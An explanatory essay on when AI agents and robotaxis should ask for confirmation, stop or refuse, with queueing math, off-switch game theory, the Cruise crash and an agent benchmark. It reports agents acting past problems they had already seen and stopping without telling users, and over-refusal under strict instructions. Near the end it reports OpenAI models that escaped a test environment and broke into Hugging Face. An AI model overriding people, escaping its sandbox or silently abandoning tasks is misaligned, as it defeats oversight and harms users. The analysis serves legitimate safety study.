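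Waymo had added the check as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and said it had worked well in smaller outages. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo product director said the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals was part of the cause, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By then Waymo had changed the rule. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. Waymo also said it had improved its emergency staffing, but wouldn't tell the city's supervisors how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

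### What the stalled cars did

Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to congestion. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. Another stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, although the first crew had already arrived. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

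It is much harder to tell how much of this the confirmation rule caused. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Waymo later disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Only 829 Waymos drove in the area, and some stopped more than once, so KQED and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, were wrong to take this to mean that over 1,500 cars had stalled. The count also includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic. One of the incidents that hindered firefighters happened at about 2:20 pm, well before requests surged, but the ambulance delay and the blocked fire crew happened during the surge.

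Waymo hasn't published where each car stopped or for how long, and the city's filing doesn't include what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. There is also no public count of the unsafe crossings the check prevented, on that day or any other. Without this information, nobody can work out whether the rule raised total harm. But Waymo decided that its cars should request confirmation less often in a blackout, which suggests it thought the old rule was too strict for those conditions.

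Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts initially suspected the blackout had taken down phone networks and cut the cars off from remote staff. But Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", in which the company couldn't help so many cars at once. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits Koopman's explanation better. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

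### Why the wait grows so quickly

Queueing theory explains how a rule that costs seconds on one day can cost much longer on another. Suppose one reviewer answers requests in a minute on average, which makes 60 an hour, and requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. As long as λ is below 60, the mean time between asking and getting an answer, in hours, is

W = 1/(60 − λ).

To see why, let L be the average number of requests waiting or under review. A new request finds L others ahead of it on average, and each request takes an average of a sixtieth of an hour to review, so W = (L + 1)/60. L also equals the arrival rate times the average time each request spends waiting or under review, so L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives the formula. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that the time left on a review doesn't depend on how long it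 has already taken.

At 40 requests an hour the mean time is 3 minutes, and at 57 it is 20 minutes. At 60 or more, the wait keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at that rate. The reviewer works at the same speed throughout, but a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little slack, so a few slow answers in a row leave a queue that takes a long time to clear.

A stricter confirmation rule raises λ, because the agent asks about cases where it would previously have acted. In an invented example, a group of agents faces 100 doubtful decisions an hour. Their confidence in these decisions is accurate and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. An agent asks whenever its confidence is below a threshold, and the reviewer is always right. A wrong action causes 100 units of harm, and each minute of waiting causes 1.

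| Confidence threshold | Requests per hour | Mean wait | Hourly harm from wrong actions | Hourly harm from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (never ask) | 0 | none | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 1.5 minutes | 1,600 | 30 | 1,630 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 3 minutes | 900 | 120 | 1,020 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 6 minutes | 625 | 300 | 925 |
| 0.785 | 57 | 20 minutes | 462 | 1,140 | 1,602 |
| 0.8 | 60 | Grows without limit | 400 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

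Total harm is lowest at a threshold of about 0.74, where it is well under half of what it would be if the agents never asked for confirmation. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.785 undoes more than 40% of that reduction, and raising it slightly further makes the system fail altogether.

Chow's rule sets the threshold from the harm caused by handing a case over, and it would give a badly wrong threshold here if a designer used the figure from a quiet day. On a quiet day, a request takes one minute of the reviewer's time and causes 1 unit of harm, compared with 100 for an error, so the rule gives a threshold of 0.99. At that threshold, the agents would send 98 requests an hour to a reviewer who can answer 60.

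Each request for confirmation also delays the others, and by more when the reviewer is busier. Going from 40 requests an hour to 41 adds about nine seconds to the mean wait, while going from 57 to 58 adds ten minutes. An agent that considers only its own delay will therefore ask too often when the queue is long, and a rule that looks right for one agent may be much too strict for a thousand agents that share a reviewer.

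### When everyone asks for the same reason

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which is optimistic. If an average of 40 independent requests arrive each hour, about one hour in 500 will bring 60 or more. A manager could reasonably staff for 60 and expect few problems.

In a blackout, however, many cars request confirmation at once for the same reason. Suppose a power cut produces 100 requests within a few minutes. The reviewer needs 100 minutes to answer those alone. If the usual 40 an hour keep coming, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes five hours to clear. Even 1,000 extra requests in one evening would raise the month's average by only about 1.4 an hour, so the problem would become clear only in a load test or a real emergency.

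Waiting agents can also cause new requests. Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which might then need help too. If every three requests lead on average to one more, 40 original requests an hour become 40/(1 − 1/3) = 60, enough to use up what seemed like plenty of spare capacity in the queue.

Waymo hasn't made public how close it normally runs to its limit. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo said it plans staffing from request rates by city, time of day and expected trips.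 Such a forecast would track ordinary demand well, but it wouldn't predict a surge in requests caused by a substation fire.

A shortage of staff may not fully explain the backlog, though. If each of 70 people took 30 seconds per request, they could answer 8,400 an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars reportedly crossed all day. But those workers also serve other cities, each may answer only the types of request they have trained for, and gridlock would have produced other kinds of request. Before Waymo explained the backlog, Smith speculated that companies in this industry sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which could cause "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of staff would produce. Waymo has since said it created a system for prioritising problems, according to SFCTA.

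Waymo also writes in its letter that its cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that in the vast majority of cases a car resolves the question before anyone answers. These requests do little harm when the queue is long, because the car can go on without a reply. A long queue causes trouble when rules require the agent to stand still until it gets one. Where waiting is dangerous, a designer could let the agent ask without making it wait, though it would then sometimes act before a person could correct it.

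A company can also avoid the queue by withdrawing its agents in advance. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo suspended its San Francisco service before a series of storms in November 2026, after its cars had held up traffic during flooding the week before. This keeps stalled cars off the streets, but passengers have to find another way to travel in bad weather.

### When the person is wrong

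Reviewers can give wrong answers, a possibility the queue example left out. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), so details may change.

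The car had correctly stopped for the bus, and the confirmation step led it to drive past. It might have passed the bus even without the check, since Austin's school district had reported several other incidents of Waymos passing stopped buses, and the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles the month before to update their software. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. But the incident weakens the assurance all seven companies gave Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, because this car followed it. The worker who gave the advice was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, which the senator's report criticises, can't explain the mistake.

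Errors like this limit how strict a confirmation rule should be, even when answers arrive instantly. If all mistakes are equally harmful, asking reduces harm only when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the agent acting alone. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, raising the agent's confidence threshold for acting alone from 0.95 to 0.99 hands over cases that the agent is more likely to get right, so those cases take longer and are more likely to go wrong.

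The reviewer may also become less accurate as the rule gets stricter. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests out of habit when nearly all of them are harmless. A stricter rule encourages it because the reviewer gets more requests and most of the additional ones are safe.

Suppose a reviewer gets 40 requests a day, four of them harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. Two more harmful actions a day don't trigger the rule and go ahead without review, so on average 2.4 harmful actions a day get through. A stricter rule sends those two to the reviewer as well, but it raises the total to 400 requests a day, and the harmful share falls from one in ten to about one in 67. If the reviewer still catches 90%, only 0.6 harmful actions a day get through. If the reviewer starts to skim and catches only 50%, three get through, which is more than before. The stricter rule lets fewer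 harmful actions through only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of them.

The figures are invented, but any company with such a rule could make the same comparison. It would need to know how often reviewers stop a harmful action, which can't be determined from a high approval rate. In this example, 98.5% of requests are harmless, so reviewers who approve 98.5% may be reading each one carefully, or they may be clicking through and missing some of the six harmful ones. The company could test this by inserting requests that should clearly be refused and counting how many are approved.

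A backlog makes careful review even harder. Waymo says in its letter that it grades remote workers on both correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies those who make a mistake. These measures are sensible on a quiet day, but when cars are queueing at every intersection, a worker who takes an extra ten seconds to look at the scene again keeps everyone else waiting.

### When deferring is worth it

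*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known model from research on AI control, starts from the opposite concern, that an agent might not let people stop it at all. In the model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a human, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

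Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about U. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good.

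Human error changes the result. Let G be the expected gain from the good case, here 9, and D the expected damage from the bad case, here 5. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eD. Acting is worth G − D. Waiting is therefore the better of the two only if

e < D/(G + D),

which is 5/14, or about 36%. This leaves plenty of room for error. But if the good case has a probability of 99%, G is 9.9 and D is 0.5, and the human may be wrong in at most 4.8% of cases. The more reliable the agent becomes, the more reliable its reviewer has to be for confirmation to help.

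The off-switch game doesn't include a delay, and adding one makes the condition for waiting harder to meet. If waiting causes c units of harm, it is better than acting only when (1 − e)D − eG is greater than c. In the original example, the left side is 3.6 when the human errs 10% of the time. A queue that causes 4 units of harm per request would therefore make asking worse than acting, even with a human that reliable.

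Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a human whose errors depend on the stakes. They assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The human allows the action with probability π(U), and typically makes mistakes when little depends on the choice. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

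where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The expected slope E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the true value of the action. Multiplied by the robot's uncertainty, it gives the benefit of consulting someone who knows better. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would lose if the interruptions were as random as lightning. Deferring lowers value when Δ is negative, which happens when the robot is fairly sure of itself and the human's decisions have little to do with what is at stake.

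Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, where giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A tired reviewer with hundreds of prompts to get through is a much better judge than a toddler, but fatigue can also make the approval rate depend less on the content of the request. As that happens, π becomes flatter and the benefit of asking shrinks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five summary statistics.

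A designer could make an agent defer more by making it less sure of itself, which resembles raising a confidence threshold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its user wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

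### When the agent's model is wrong

These results could be read as an argument for letting capable agents overrule people, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out how far that argument holds. In the paper's model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take some action. The human knows what outcomes are worth but sometimes gives a bad order. The robot doesn't know what they are worth, so it learns about the human's preferences from the orders.

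Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that acts on its best estimate of what the human wants. They prove that the second robot does at least as well in every round if it reasons correctly from a correct model. It can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Blind obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. With a more erratic human, the second robot's advantage is eventually larger but takes longer to appear, because erratic orders are poorer evidence of what the human wants.

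All this depends on the robot having the right model. Milli and colleagues simulated a human who cared about several features of each action, and left some of those features out of the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. It couldn't detect the problem from its value estimates, because they ignored the missing features. Adding irrelevant features to the model did far less damage. A robot with these extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed.

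The break-even formulas use the agent's own estimate of p or U. A missing feature makes that estimate wrong without making it look uncertain, which is a good reason to keep a person in the loop even when the agent's confidence is high. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its preferred method of inference would have led it to follow a first order. If the robot's model is correct, it would nearly always have done so. Otherwise, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulation, the test recovered some of the value lost to missing features and lost almost none when the model was complete.

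In their analysis, the human answers immediately, but unfamiliar conditions can overload the reviewers at the same time as they make the agent's model unreliable. The blackout did both, so neither more obedience nor more independence would have fully solved the problem. Waymo's main change to the cars fits the analysis of missing features rather well. Each car had been judging a dark signal without enough information about the wider outage. The change told the cars that the whole district had lost power, which a remote worker might otherwise have had to tell each car separately.

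## Stopping and half-finished tasks

The robotaxis in San Francisco stood still while they waited for an answer, and many safety rules make an agent do the same when they block an action. Stopping in an intersection is as much a choice as driving on, because the car holds up everyone behind it. Yet doing nothing seems neutral, and some training methods even use it as the baseline for measuring an agent's side effects.

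Stopping can do harm for two reasons. Conditions may change after the agent stops, so a state that was safe at first can become unsafe. The agent may also have made only part of a change before it stopped. If it has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, stopping leaves the company with two incomplete databases, which is worse than having all the records in either one.

### The freezing robot

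Engineers have long known about a version of this in robots that move through crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or swerves needlessly.

Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot and will reach it in 2.5 seconds. The gap between them is 2.5 metres wide, and the robot needs 0.6 metres to pass. The robot can't be sure where they will be by then, because the standard deviation of each person's sideways position grows by 0.25 metres a second, reaching 0.625 metres when they meet. A safety rule that keeps the robot one standard deviation clear of each person leaves 1.25 metres of the gap, so the robot drives through, but a rule requiring two standard deviations leaves it no room to pass.

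In general, with a gap g, a robot of width w, and an uncertainty that grows by σ a second, the robot can plan to pass people it will meet in t seconds only if the required number of standard deviations, k, satisfies

k ≤ (g − w) / (2σt).

Here the limit is about 1.5. As the people come closer, t shrinks and the gap reopens, so in a quiet hall the robot would only be delayed. In a crowd, more people keep coming, and the robot may never find a path that satisfies the rule.

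Trautman and Krause argue that the robot can't find a way through a crowd because its planner predicts each person's path as though the robot weren't there. People get through dense crowds every day because others make room for them. Earlier researchers had tried to improve the predictions or artificially cap the uncertainty, but Trautman and Krause argue that neither addresses the cause. If the gap between two people is only half a metre, the robot can't plan a way between them even when it predicts both of their paths perfectly.

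Trautman and Krause therefore predict all the paths together. They start with a separate probability distribution for each path, p_R for the robot's and p₁ to pₙ for the people's. They then multiply these by an interaction term ψ:

p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) p_R(f_R) p₁(f₁) … pₙ(fₙ),

where each f is a whole path. The term ψ is close to zero if any two paths come too near each other at the same moment, and close to one if they all stay apart. Combinations in which everybody shifts a little therefore become the most probable. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part of it. In the half-metre gap, each person needs to step only 15 centimetres aside to leave 0.8 metres, which is enough.

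The obvious risk is that somebody doesn't step aside, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. A robot that relies on cooperation has to keep checking that people are cooperating, and move slowly enough to stop if they aren't. The method also doesn't show that freezing causes more harm than it prevents. A robot that freezes in a wide hall is merely less useful, because it wastes time and makes people walk around it, but freezing in a narrow hospital corridor might be much worse.

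Other researchers have tried to keep the robot out of situations where it would have to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks out a "potential freezing zone" and steers the robot around it. The robot has to decide early, while it still has several safe paths. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* deals with robots that have also lost track of their position. The robots learn to coordinate with the people around them and then move to a spot with features they can recognise, since standing still would give them little new information about where they are.

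### Pulling over after a crash

Cruise programmed its robotaxis to pull over so that they wouldn't stop in traffic. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It then tried to pull over, and that manoeuvre badly hurt her.

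*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an investigation report Cruise (2024) commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

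The car's response to a collision depended on what it had hit and where. Its software wrongly registered a side impact, partly because the woman was so close that the car's body blocked the laser sensors' view of much of her. According to Cruise's recall notice, published by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, this error made the car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. A camera on the left side showed the woman's lower legs the whole time, but the software never classified them. The car stopped only because a wheel began to spin against her legs and the software wrongly identified the spinning as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have kept going for up to 100 feet.

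Engineers call the state that Cruise's car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, which doesn't guarantee minimal risk. Cruise ranked faults on five levels, with responses ranging from continuing to drive for the rest of the day, to pulling over, to stopping quickly in its lane. But the levels depended on how well the car could still drive, and this car could drive perfectly well but didn't have an accurate picture of what was underneath it.

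Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over so hastily because they had been heavily criticised for stalling and blocking traffic. This is only a plausible guess, but if it is right, an attempt to reduce the harm from stopped cars contributed to a worse injury.

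It is not entirely clear how much worse the manoeuvre made the woman's injuries. Koopman says it undoubtedly made them much more severe, while NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* says only that it could increase the risk of injury. Nobody has published how many further collisions Cruise's cars avoided by moving out of traffic after a crash, so the overall effect of the rule is unknown. Still, a short wait after hitting a person would have had little downside here. A fallback that suits this situation would have been wrong in the blackout, and vice versa, because Waymo's cars did harm by waiting for remote staff and Cruise's car did harm by moving without waiting.

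### The harm of leaving a task unfinished

A software agent that stops can easily leave a job half done. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later, so a wrong step affects everything after it. A correct step can have the same effect if the agent stops before finishing the job.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move them to a later flight, and the agent has to cancel the old booking and make a new one. The figures are invented. Keeping the old flight against the traveller's wishes causes 1 unit of harm, a wrong new booking causes 10, and having no flight at all causes 50. By Chow's rule, if s is the harm of leaving the task as it stands and w is the harm of finishing it wrongly, the agent should continue when its confidence is above

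1 − s/w.

Before the cancellation, s is 1 and the threshold is 0.9. After it, s is 50 and the threshold falls below zero, so even a booking that is certainly wrong is better than none. An agent that is 80% confident should therefore keep the old flight. But if it has already cancelled that flight, it should book the new one, because the expected harm is 2 if it books and 50 if it stops. A rule that requires 90% confidence at every step would correctly prevent the cancellation, but it would also prevent an agent that had already cancelled from booking the new flight.

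The agent should also consider the second step before taking the first. If there is a 5% chance that the later flight is full, cancelling first carries an expected harm of 2.5 from that risk alone, compared with 1 for leaving things as they are. The agent can avoid the risk by checking for a seat first, or by making the new booking before it cancels the old one. If it books first and something goes wrong before it cancels, the traveller has two tickets, which is annoying and perhaps expensive, but they can still fly. Databases avoid a similar problem by using transactions, which either complete every change in a group or undo them all.

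Checks at every step make unfinished tasks more common. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which changes something, and a check before each step stops the agent 2% of the time. About 18% of tasks then go unfinished, 2% before the agent has changed anything and 16% partway through. With a stricter check that stops the agent 5% of the time, 40% go unfinished, 5% before any change and 35% partway through. If the agent ran the same ten checks before it started, just as many tasks would go undone, but none would be left half done. However, some problems only appear along the way, so no agent can do all of its checking in advance.

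### Agents that notice too late

*AgentAbstain*, the benchmark on which nearly every model tended to act rather than abstain, is the most detailed test so far of whether agents stop when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as booking travel, managing files and transferring money. Each pair has one task the agent should do and one it should decline or ask about, and the two differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. The agent could spot the problem from the request or the list of tools in 166 pairs, but had to start work to find it in the other 97.

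An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, and its *paired accuracy* is the share of pairs it passes. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. The product of these rates, 47.6%, is close to the actual rate at which models passed both halves of a pair, so success at a task barely predicted whether a model would recognize when to decline it. Within each model, the correlation between passing one half and passing the other was slightly negative, averaging −0.10. The main finding is therefore that agents abstain too little, and the benchmark is not evidence that they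 are too cautious in general.

On the tasks to decline, *AgentAbstain* separates what the agent did from what it told the user:

| Outcome | Went ahead? | Told the user it was declining, or asked? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | No | Yes | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | No | No | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

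Unfinished tasks do the most damage in post-hoc abstention, when an agent stops after it has already acted. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. They could have found the contradiction by reading the whole request before cancelling. *AgentAbstain* also describes a version in which the request made sense but no suitable replacement was available, which a search beforehand would have revealed. Either way, the traveller ended up with no flight. The agents needed to be more cautious before cancelling, and once they had cancelled, they needed to be more willing to continue.

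Such cases made up only 115 runs across all the models, although GPT-5.1 produced them in about one in ten runs where it should have declined a task that involved changing something. For the 97 pairs in which the problem appeared only during the work, *AgentAbstain* also recorded when each agent could first have seen it. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already seen the problem and went ahead anyway. In another 23% it never came across the problem, and in 3% it acted too early to have seen it. In one task, the user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless a check on the traveller succeeded, but the checking tool returned only errors. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, whereas GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. GPT-5.5 already had all the information it needed, so looking ahead would not have helped.

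An agent can also stop without saying so. In the benchmark, these silent runs did no direct harm because the agent took no critical actions. In practice, a user who hears nothing may assume the job is done or not know how far the agent got. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently in 37.6% of its runs on tasks it should have declined. *AgentAbstain* counts silent stops as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the best paired accuracy to 74.7%.

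The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Its simulated environments change only when the agent changes them, so waiting never makes anything worse, and the benchmark can't capture the kind of harm that the stalled robotaxis caused. Luo, Wen and Wang pay more attention to timing in *Agentic Abstention*, recording whether an agent stops as soon as it could know that a task is impossible, stops after some pointless further steps, or continues until its allowance of steps runs out. In *AgentAbstain*, agents that stopped did so fairly quickly, making an average of 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls after the problem appeared, depending on the model.

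The newest models tested in *AgentAbstain* are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since replaced them, and results for the newer models don't seem to be available. Between earlier generations, Claude and Gemini models became better at declining tasks, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at declining them. It is therefore unclear whether the latest models still have the problem, or to what degree.

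### The same instruction for different agents

*AgentAbstain* also tested what happens when a developer makes the rule stricter. It gave three models an added instruction to check, before acting, that the request was clear, consistent and possible with the available tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

| Model | Instruction | Correct on tasks to do | Correct on tasks to decline | Paired accuracy |
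|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 85% | 75% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 88% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56% | 93% | 51% |

The instruction greatly helped Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had acted far too readily. It made them stop more often and distinguish the two kinds of task more accurately. But its wording drew on knowledge of the problems in the test, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere.

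Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 was about as likely to wrongly abstain from a task as to wrongly attempt one. The instruction made it more cautious but hardly any better at telling which tasks it should do. The share of tasks it should have done but abstained from rose from 19% to 41%. A milder instruction, which allowed it to ask or decline, had a similar but smaller effect and lowered its paired accuracy to about 56%.

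Whether the stricter instruction makes outcomes worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of failure causes. For Claude Opus 4.7, it lowered performance by 19.7 percentage points on legitimate tasks and raised it by 13.9 points on tasks that called for restraint. With equal numbers of each, total harm would rise if failing to do a legitimate task caused more than about 70% of the harm of wrongly going ahead. If only one task in ten called for restraint, the threshold would fall to about a thirteenth. The harm from failing at many everyday tasks is probably below even this lower threshold, but the harm from leaving someone without a flight is not.

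### When to stop midway

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution says Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline to perform it rather than stop halfway through. It adds that during long autonomous tasks, the best time to pause for a person's approval is usually just before a destructive step.

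This agrees with the flight example, where nearly all the value of caution came before the cancellation. The advice on destructive steps also helps when the agent can't see a problem at the start. An agent about to delete the old database has often done a lot of work, but hasn't yet done anything it can't undo.

But an agent could take the advice too far and finish a task just because it had started. In *AgentAbstain*, most failures involving a problem discovered mid-task came from agents that saw the problem and carried on, so a general instruction to finish what they start would make many agents more prone to this mistake. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes instead that agents should quit when they lack confidence, because uncertainty builds up over a long series of actions and can lead to severe harm.

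Whether an agent should stop partway through a task depends on what it would leave behind. At any point, it can leave the task as it stands, undo what it has done, or finish. It should compare the harm each option would cause from then on, and work already done matters only if it changes those harms. Stopping is clearly fine if the agent has only read files or written drafts, since there is nothing to repair. If it has made changes it can easily reverse, undoing them may be better than stopping or finishing.

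Stopping can also be right when it causes real harm, if finishing would be worse. Suppose an agent has paid 120 of a company's 200 suppliers when it notices that someone has altered the remaining bank details. It should stop, even though 80 suppliers will be paid late, because continuing would send their money to a thief. Even the surgeon should stop on learning that this is the wrong patient, though only after closing the wound.

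The same comparison protects against a user who starts with harmless steps and reveals a dangerous one near the end. Such a user could exploit an absolute rule against abandoning tasks. Anthropic's wording allows Claude to stop in this case, because it only describes what Claude should ideally do.

An agent can sometimes pause a task instead of finishing or abandoning it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that blocks the next action but keeps the task open. If information is missing, the agent asks for it. If it can't tell whether an earlier step worked, it runs one limited check and hands the task over if it still can't tell. If it lacks the authority for the next step, it explains the consequences and asks for approval. Pausing works well when the half-finished state is stable. If that state is quickly getting worse, pausing can do as much harm as quitting, and the agent may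 first need to make waiting safe, for example by putting a temporary hold on a seat.

A person may also tell the agent to stop midway. The agent should obey even when it judges finishing to be better than stopping, because its model of the situation may be missing something. But the person may not know what state the task is in. For example, someone might tell a travel-booking agent to stop because they think they still have their old flight, when the agent has already cancelled it. The agent should stop and immediately report what it has done, what remains and how long the task can safely stay unfinished.

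## Assistants that refuse

An assistant that refuses a request at the outset leaves nothing half done, but the person who asked still has the problem. They may solve it themselves, ask a different model or give up, and their choice may affect other people. A rule against helping with hacking tools, for example, affects people who defend computer systems as well as those who attack them.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

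In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's responders used language models to reconstruct the attack. The models had to build a timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

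The responders first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. They needed to send these models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no provider's filter checked the team's requests.

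The evidence that the refusals led to a worse outcome is thin. With GLM-5.2, the analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. The company doesn't report how much time the blocked requests wasted, or that any damage resulted. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says the switch delayed the response, but not by how much. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which also uses language models, had already detected the attack, so the refusals hampered its investigation but not its detection. Running the model in-house also had the advantage that the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials referenced in the log outside the company. Hugging Face added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

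Few organisations could have switched to an open-weight model as easily as Hugging Face did. Bianco points out that hosting such models is the company's business. A hospital under the same attack, with no such model ready, would probably have had to read the log by hand.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had escaped from a test environment while looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test and left out the filters it uses in its products. The incident therefore supports both sides of the argument about refusals, because refusals hindered the defenders, but the attack also showed what such models can do with fewer refusals.

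### Who can go elsewhere

A refusal matters only if the person can't get equally good help somewhere else. Suppose a share q of the requests in some class come from people who would misuse the answer. Each misuse does D units of harm, and each legitimate user who goes without help suffers B. Let s_m be the chance that a misuser finds equally good help elsewhere, and s_l the same chance for a legitimate user. Refusing the whole class lowers total harm if

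q (1 − s_m) D > (1 − q)(1 − s_l) B.

The table uses invented figures, with one misuser in every 100 requests, D = 200 and B = 1.

| Misusers who find help elsewhere | Legitimate users who find help elsewhere | Harm prevented per 100 requests | Harm caused per 100 requests |
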